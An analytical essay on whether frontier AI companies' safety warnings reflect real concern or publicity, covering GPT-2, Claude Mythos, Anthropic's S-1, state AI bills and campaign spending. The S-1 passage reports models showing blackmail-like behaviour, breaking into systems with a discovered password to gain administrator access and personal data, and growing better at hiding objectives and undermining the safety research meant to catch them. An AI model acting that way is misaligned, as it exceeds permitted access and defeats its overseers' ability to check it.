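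### A film and a less comfortable book

The documentary *The AI Doc*, which opened in American cinemas in March 2026, follows the director Daniel Roher as he tries to decide how frightened to be about AI before the birth of his child. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis gave him interviews. Appearing in a film doesn't mean endorsing its argument, and this one includes optimists as well as people who expect catastrophe. An interview with a sympathetic director is also an easy way for a chief executive to look thoughtful in front of a large audience, and refusing might have looked worse than taking part.

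Yudkowsky and Nate Soares asked for much more in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with current methods will cause human extinction, and that governments should agree to stop the attempt. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry wrote endorsements for the book. No sitting head of a frontier company wrote one, but Emmett Shear did. He had run OpenAI for less than three days while its board was trying to replace Altman.

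Four months later, without naming the book, Amodei criticised people who think about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He wrote that those who argue catastrophe is inevitable mistake a vague theory for proof. This is consistent with what he told Yudkowsky in 2013, when he had no company to protect, so it would be unfair to attribute his disagreement to money. Even so, endorsing Yudkowsky and Soares' book would have required a chief executive to explain why the company was still open, which endorsing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did not.

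## Whether warnings win customers and investors

A company's warning about its own model is a better test of the publicity explanation than the books its chief executive reads, because outsiders can eventually compare the warning with the model and see how customers and investors acted after the warning. The two best-known cases are OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Each company held its model back from general release, saying it was too dangerous.

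### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It had trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but the model could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and releasing a much smaller version. EFF, a digital rights group, said OpenAI also withheld the training code and the full dataset, and criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

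Others accused OpenAI of seeking hype. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), written by a former OpenAI intern, discusses the accusation. The writer was nevertheless "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. In late 2016, the writer had searched the output of an earlier kind of system for a single plausible sentence.

Later evidence supported only part of the warning. Research by OpenAI's partners confirmed that GPT-2's text could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect. But OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released by August, and it knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, as *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts. In November, OpenAI ended the delay of only a few months by releasing the largest version, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Perhaps GPT-2 was less dangerous than the company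 had feared, or perhaps spammers didn't yet think it was worth the trouble.

OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 for free, so it earned nothing from the model directly. But the company got a lot of attention, and within months it was testifying in Congress about synthetic media. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, though a capable model would probably have impressed Microsoft without the warning.

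The attention also brought some criticism. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, so OpenAI was creating one. That is a sensible reason to rehearse on a fairly harmless model, but a company could also use it to excuse any false alarm.

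### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a better case in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing to help them secure their own software. On June 2 it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) adds that Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

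Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The evidence was less clear on how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

The warning was therefore at least partly accurate, and the seven-month lead is consistent with Anthropic's guess about when rivals would catch up. The warning may still have been publicity, because a true warning can also advertise a model. Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting Mythos, but it also got its best model into some 200 organisations, many of them possible customers. It didn't restrict that class of model for long. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some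 requests to a weaker model.

In May, a month after the Mythos announcement, private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The warning may have excited them, but it came with an unusually capable model. Anthropic could have told investors about the model without a warning, by publishing its test results and putting it on sale.

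### What Anthropic told investors

Investors could sue Anthropic if the S-1 it published on October 26 misled them. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's most famous sentence in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and the concern is that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't take proper precautions. Anthropic reports this concern without quite endorsing it. The sentence includes no probability, although Amodei has given one in public.

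Anthropic was similarly restrained about loss of control in its S-1. In September, Amodei had warned that within 6 to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). In the S-1, Anthropic wrote that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and described how this could affect its business.

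The S-1 is blunter about what has already gone wrong. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing discloses behaviour resembling blackmail, as well as break-ins by four Claude models. In one break-in, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The company also wrote that its success depends on building the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

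Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked out a less dramatic admission that may matter more: a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it, because Claude writes a large share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the cost of a catastrophe.

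Some of these admissions would make poor advertising. A bank might be impressed that Claude can hack, but it won't like reading that Anthropic's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". If publicity were the main purpose, we'd expect fewer such disclosures. However, the law required Anthropic to tell investors about serious known problems, so the disclosures are weak evidence of unusual honesty.

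Anthropic also told investors that its safety advocacy could hurt it. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for staff. The company expects to keep speaking out anyway. The risk was real, since Trump had already attacked Amodei on social media in September, and the company was in court over its dispute with the Pentagon.

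Warnings can also hurt a company in court. Anthropic's statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). If somebody used Claude to build a weapon, the victims' lawyers could quote Amodei's essays to show that the company knew about the danger. So the same warning could protect Anthropic from lawsuits by shareholders, because it had told them about the risk, but help other people sue it.

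### How unusual the risk section is

Anthropic's risk section is very long, but length is a crude measure of fear.

| Filing | Length of the risk section | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 words, or 93 of 335 pages | Mills, Ortutay |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 words | Mills |
| SpaceX | 38 of more than 250 pages | Ortutay |
| Meta | 15,600 words | Mills |

Anthropic's risk section is more than four times as long as Meta's was when it went public as Facebook in 2012. But Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that isn't known for warning of catastrophe, wrote one almost three-quarters as long as Anthropic's. Much of Anthropic's section also covers ordinary problems, such as losing key staff, depending on a few large customers and running short of computing power.

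A long list of risks can also leave out harms that a company's products do to other people. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, compared the S-1 with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. He found that it mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions people losing skills because a machine does their work. The S-1 includes harms because they might cost Anthropic money, and Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document about harms to the public. He has an interest in the comparison because he created the register. Still, the missing harms make AI sound less impressive, as Andrew Ng's version of the publicity explanation would predict.

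### Why the danger is played down

Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is downplaying the danger "quite a lot". They can both be right, because the S-1 is extreme compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders say. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission but also wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The S-1 mentions existential risk briefly, in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem.

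If fear raised Anthropic's value, it would be odd to tone it down in a document written for people about to buy its shares. A defender of the publicity explanation could reply that newspapers had already spread the fear, so the lawyers didn't need to add to it. The company's roadshow video is a better test, because its purpose was to sell shares. According to Inquisitr, Amodei said in it that "we can create an age of miracles". He also said that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully, but his pitch to investors was about the benefits.

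Ordinary legal caution explains most of the risk section. Risk factors help shield a company from future liability, as Wang (2026) noted for Reuters, and listing an unlikely risk has little downside. After years of public warnings from Amodei, Anthropic could hardly have left out extinction. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI predicted that the lawyers would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability.

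The same caution may explain the mild tone of Anthropic's S-1. Wang found that SpaceX's filing was far more cautious about data centres in space and settlements on Mars than Musk had recently been in public. Both companies' filings were more restrained than their chief executives' public statements, even though Musk had been optimistic and Amodei alarmed. We therefore can't infer from the S-1 that Anthropic privately thinks the danger is small.

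Ortutay offers a third reading, in which enormous risk combined with enormous potential is "in some ways" Anthropic's main selling point. The founders' letter in the filing partly supports this, since it calls AI so powerful that people can use it "for ill as well as good". But Anthropic also wrote that AI would change every sector of the economy more than electricity or the internet did. An investor who believes that can see that the company could be valuable without hearing about extinction.

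### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX is a useful comparison because it took over xAI in February 2026, and Musk has warned about AI since 2014. Before SpaceX's prospectus came out, former OpenAI employees and several nonprofits wrote to investors that they needed more information about xAI's risks. They asked whether SpaceX would keep competing at the frontier and whether it would adopt its peers' safety practices, according to JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*.

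SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, lists more immediate risks from AI, including deepfakes, bias, sycophancy and "AI deception". It warns that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of the company's chatbot, Grok, carry heightened risks, and discloses investigations into allegations that people used the company's AI to make sexual images without consent. Critics accuse the industry of hiding such harms behind talk of extinction, but the threat of litigation led SpaceX to put them near the front of its risk factors.

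SpaceX also told investors that if it handled concerns about responsible AI badly, the public could lose confidence and adoption of its products could slow. Anthropic similarly wrote that a serious incident at any frontier company could cause a public backlash and hurt its business. Both companies were legally liable for what they told investors, and both said public alarm could hurt their business. This is only moderate evidence against the publicity explanation, because a company wouldn't use a list of risks to mention that a warning might also attract customers.

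OpenAI's prospectus would be the closest comparison to Anthropic's, because Altman has also warned about extinction for years. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named Cooley and Wachtell as the law firms working on OpenAI's offering in September, and suggested risk factors of its own, the first being the collapse of civilisation. OpenAI's actual prospectus should help show whether Anthropic's wording is particular to the company or standard practice among securities lawyers.

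### What buyers did

The warnings didn't frighten investors away from Anthropic. It priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, more than 50% above its May valuation. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, and the shares opened 34% above the offer price on November 19 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Up to 20% of the offering was for retail investors, so the buyers weren't necessarily all technology funds (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

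It is much harder to say whether the warnings made investors pay more. Banks often set the offer price low enough that the shares are likely to rise on the first day. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, the previous record, with a risk section less than half as long as Anthropic's. Investors in both companies were also paying for very fast growth.

Anthropic's customers seem to care more about how good its models are than about its warnings. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, which was slow for the company. That quarter included both the disclosure of the summer break-ins and Amodei's call for slower progress. Mowshowitz blames the slower growth on several unpopular versions of Claude Opus and an impressive rival from OpenAI, and also cites claims that demand is seasonal. The September warnings came too late in the quarter to affect revenue much either way.

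These figures are circumstantial evidence because none of them isolates the effect of a warning. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come a little closer, since their headlines made readers think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the researchers didn't ask whether anyone would pay more for AI as a result. A researcher could test this directly by showing two groups of business buyers the same model, adding a warning for one group, and comparing how much each group offered to pay.

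To test whether warnings win over investors, economists would use an event study. They work out how a company's shares usually move with the market, then check whether the shares do better or worse than expected on the day of an announcement. Suppose Anthropic's shares usually move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. If the market falls 1% on the day of a warning, the shares would be expected to fall 1.5%, so a rise of 0.5% is two percentage points better than expected. One such day could easily be luck, so the method needs many warnings, preferably on days with no other news.

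Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 19, so there are very few days to study. An obvious one is November 30, when the company moved a training run to January. But OpenAI proposed its limits on superintelligence the same day, so investors could have been reacting to either announcement.

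## Which laws the companies support and fight

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed safety standards, independent audits, and a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licences. He also said the rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source developers. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

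Critics often cite the testimony as an example of regulatory capture. How a company responds to specific bills is better evidence than a general request for a law, because a bill lists specific duties and applies to only some firms. If companies warn about AGI in order to capture regulation, we would expect them to support bills that cost their rivals more than themselves.

### Europe's AI Act

In June 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, the company argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The high-risk label would have brought heavy duties. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave models like GPT-3 a separate, lighter set. In May, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, but within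 days he said it had no plans to go.

OpenAI had a reasonable case, since the same model can be used to write a birthday poem, which hardly needs regulating, or to screen job applicants. Lighter duties would also have helped Google and Microsoft, so asking for them was a poor way to hold back competitors. The request fits a broader kind of capture, in which the whole industry gets weaker rules, and which worried most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. The distraction explanation fits too, because OpenAI was asking for strict rules on future systems and mild ones on the product it was selling.

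The final Act requires the makers of the largest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code on how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

### SB 1047

American states began writing their own AI laws while Congress hesitated. Three of these laws are the best test of the capture explanation, because the companies had to take positions on specific duties.

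| Bill | Main duties | Firms covered | For | Against, or seeking changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed September 2024) | Safety plan, yearly outside audit, ability to shut a model down, liability for catastrophic harm | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
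| SB 53, California (signed September 2025) | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Developers of models over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz |
| RAISE Act, New York (signed December 2025) | Much like SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | Much like SB 53 | Anthropic and OpenAI, once the governor had softened it | Andreessen Horowitz; Leading the Future, a campaign group |

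Some of the best-known start-up investors opposed SB 1047, even though it didn't apply to start-ups unless they spent very large sums on training. They had a real reason to oppose it, because many start-ups build on open-weight models that a large company releases for free, and the bill could have made that company liable for a catastrophe someone else caused with its model. If Meta had stopped releasing its weights, start-ups would have lost a free source of models.

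OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their models on computers they control, so SB 1047 would have been easier for them to comply with than for Meta. The capture explanation predicts that both would have campaigned hard for it. But only 15 months after Altman had asked for something stricter, OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that AI safety was a matter for the federal government.

Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the bill, mainly so that California couldn't penalise a company before a catastrophe had happened. They accepted many of its suggestions, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though he wasn't certain. Amodei later explained his "mixed feelings" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that a law written too early can miss the real dangers and that requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of a company's compliance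 effort. He says Anthropic saw this happen with its own voluntary safety policy.

That is a fair point about early legislation, and also a convenient one for a company facing a new law. Either way, neither company behaved as if it wanted a strict law to hurt its rivals. Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered xAI, which seems to count in his favour. But xAI was well behind OpenAI at the time, so he may also have welcomed a law that slowed the leader.

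### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Scott Wiener, the senator who had written SB 1047, introduced a much milder bill, SB 53. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety rules, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state. It has no compulsory audit, no shutdown requirement and no new liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

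SB 53 is the episode that best fits the former congressional staffer's theory that large companies want the law to match what they already do. Anthropic was already publishing a safety policy. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei himself pointed out that its main rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also published such policies without any legal duty. A law that makes everyone continue can't give Anthropic much of an advantage over them. It mostly stops companies, including Anthropic, from quietly giving up the practice when competition gets tougher.

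OpenAI's record on SB 53 is less flattering. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety", and compared such rules to tangling up the Space Race in state regulations. It wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That month it also served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small nonprofit that backed the bill, demanding, among other things, his communications about SB 53. OpenAI said it was looking for links to Musk, whose lawsuit it was fighting.

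A year later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, listed SB 53 among the laws that the company "has supported" (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). His claim describes OpenAI's position after the bill became law much more accurately than its position while legislators were still deciding.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger RAISE Act that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53 before both companies welcomed it. Illinois then went further with SB 315, which also requires outside audits, and OpenAI endorsed that too. Even Calvin was pleasantly surprised, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

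### Attempts to block state laws

Companies that can't stop individual states from passing AI laws can ask Congress to pre-empt, or override, them, as OpenAI did in March 2025. State legislators had 741 AI bills pending at the time, and Fortune (2025) described the industry's fear of a confusing patchwork of laws as reasonable. But OpenAI offered only a voluntary framework in their place, with a single "front door" to the federal government. Axios (2025) noted that the leading companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. In May, Altman, who had asked for licences two years earlier, told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

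That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to agree. Amodei publicly opposed the freeze, arguing that AI was moving too fast for a ten-year pause and that the country could end up with no working oversight. He asked for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

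Companies' positions on federal pre-emption help distinguish concern from positioning better than their positions on state bills do. A company might sincerely prefer one federal rule to fifty state rules, but if it wants a strict rule, it will insist on seeing the federal one before state laws are overridden. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state law only with a law at least as strict as the strongest measures Anthropic was proposing, and only on the specific subjects that law covers.

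The same month, members of Congress from both parties tried to combine the two ideas. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that their 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours. The draft fits the capture explanation poorly, since the audits would have applied to four of the leading companies but not to the competitors trying to catch up with them.

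### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs brought the argument over AI laws into the November 2026 elections. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on a campaign as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidate.

The super PAC network Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

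Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to Public First's associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Reuters reported a gift of $20 million in July. The condition is less strict than it sounds, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigns.

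The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had punished Bores without getting a friendlier member of Congress. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

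OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for the campaign against one of the legislators who wrote it. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donation doesn't prove what the company wanted. Still, a legislator considering the next AI bill would probably notice the $8.1 million before OpenAI's statement of support.

Both networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

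AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate races. The $250 million figure often given in headlines includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) puts at $170 million. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) found that the two industries together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races also lost.

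Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. It is hard to give the group much credit, because the candidate it had spent the most on had lost, and anger about data centres helped Democrats in several important races. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes this backlash. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

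The campaign money counts against the idea that the industry as a whole wants strict rules to protect itself, because the industry's largest political fund was trying to get weak ones. Anthropic funded the other side, and regulatory capture could still explain that spending.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency. In June, Amodei wrote that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory testing and a government able to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic (2026) published the details the same month. Its Advanced AI Framework concentrates on biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would have to:

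- publish a safety framework, and a risk report every six months
- let an independent evaluator see the unredacted report and publish a verdict on it
- report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days
- pay penalties that grow with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue

Anthropic was less definite about who should be able to block a model, and listed several options. In one, an agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. In another, the agency would have to go to court first.

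On November 30, Amodei went further and outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, by the analyst Michael Parekh (2026), summarises them. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally, not just at release. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as sales. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, much as supervisors do in banks. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The law could also forbid training or releasing a model past certain levels of capability unless safety had kept up.

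OpenAI's proposals changed more abruptly. On June 2 it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposed building a federal framework out of the state laws, strengthening the federal agency that tests AI models, and preparing the country for attacks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the framework would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law. But Altman also told lawmakers in Washington that week to fund government testing and reject compulsory approval of models before release (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, 2026).

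By September 9, OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The rules would include "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The company also backed a federal measure that would require independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Lehane attributed some of the change to a recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face that summer, which made it harder to argue that companies could manage on their own.

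Lehane announced support for four California bills at the same time, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. He said one sets rules for AI auditors, one creates a process for approving organisations that assess AI risks, and one requires companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders. Only the fourth, on companion chatbots for children, clearly puts new duties on a company like OpenAI. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them, and its support could help only by persuading the governor to sign the bills rather than veto them.

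### Who would pay

Both companies would exempt small firms, whereas in the usual account of regulatory capture, large firms support rules that burden smaller rivals. Anthropic's framework applies to a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that earned $400 million and spent $900 million would be exempt, however capable its model was. OpenAI wants the rules to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories".

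Fixed compliance costs favour the largest companies even when small ones are exempt, because they take a larger share of revenue from a challenger that has just become large enough to be covered. Suppose an evaluation costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. Penalties that grow with revenue don't have this effect.

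Large developers of open-weight models might face a bigger problem, since they couldn't obey an order to restrict access to a model they had already released. The framework would also judge a model's risk with its safeguards in place, and users can often remove the safeguards from an open model. A rule that applies equally to every developer could still make some open releases impossible. Anthropic would benefit from that, whether or not that was the purpose. OpenAI specifically tries to avoid this outcome, and says frontier safety rules shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name".

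Anthropic already publishes much of what it wants every company to publish, but its proposals also go beyond its own practice. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic may be unwilling to do what it recommends, but a company that wanted only to turn its own habits into law would have proposed 14 days. If the legal wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, it would also slow the leader more than the companies behind it.

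Two further details are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Anthropic's framework states that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under other laws. Liability is one of the remedies that critics such as Karpf prefer, and an industry writing its own rules would normally try to remove it. Anthropic also wants to give the government power over its products while it is fighting the Pentagon in court and the president is attacking Amodei in public. A company hoping for a friendly regulator would probably have waited for a friendlier government, although Anthropic did ask for safeguards against political favouritism.

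How much a proposal reveals also depends on whether it could become law. Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", ABC News reported in September, so both companies could ask for strict rules that autumn with little risk of getting them soon. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. That makes Amodei's November outline a little riskier for Anthropic, although Trump can still veto a bill. People outside the company have responded coolly to the outline so far (Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

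### How well capture explains the record

The classic version of regulatory capture, in which leading firms want strict rules to keep out rivals, fits Altman's request for licences and perhaps Anthropic's support for SB 53. It does not fit SB 1047, which OpenAI fought and Anthropic helped to weaken. SB 1047 is the most important case because it had real force and nearly became law.

The other version, in which the industry wants weak rules, fits far more of the record. It covers OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, its 2025 request for pre-emption, the big platforms' support for the ten-year freeze, and nearly everything Leading the Future has done. It also fits part of what Anthropic did in 2024, but fits the company's conduct since then badly.

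OpenAI's positions followed the political mood quite closely. It asked for licences when ChatGPT alarmed Congress, for pre-emption when Trump took office, and for mandatory rules after a summer of break-ins. Learning from events might explain the change in 2026, but not why OpenAI became less keen on regulation in 2025, when its models were getting more capable. Anthropic's requests have become steadily stricter whether or not the political mood favoured regulation, which makes it easier to believe that they reflect what its leaders think.

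Amodei has acknowledged that calling for regulation gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture. The accusation can be partly right without being a reason to reject the rule. A restaurant with a clean kitchen gains when the city starts inspecting kitchens, because its dirtier competitors have to pay for cleaning. Diners also get sick less often. But if the restaurant wrote the inspection rules, the city should check whether they require a clean kitchen or the brand of oven the restaurant owns. For AI, that means looking most closely at the parts of a proposal that favour one business model, such as the treatment of open weights, and giving less weight to the fact that the company proposing an audit expects to pass it.

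## Whether safety promises have been kept

While Congress argued about binding rules, AI companies made voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. Keeping an expensive promise is better evidence of concern than making one. But outsiders can credit a company with keeping a promise only if they know exactly what it promised and what it did, and both have been surprisingly hard to find out.

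### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. The 16 companies promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming
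- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- use AI on big problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people understand it

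These promises are too general to score directly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and access only for staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or newspaper reports.

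OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. The first seven companies to sign did much better than the eight that followed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' existing business. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the promises changed a company's behavior.

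The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The paper is inconsistent, though, because its detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which would mean ten zeros and an average of 23%.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights, so a company that kept quiet about good security gets the same score as one that had none. Companies have decent reasons to keep quiet, since a detailed description of their security could help thieves. They also hadn't promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. Some of the signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the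 three indicators, so others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

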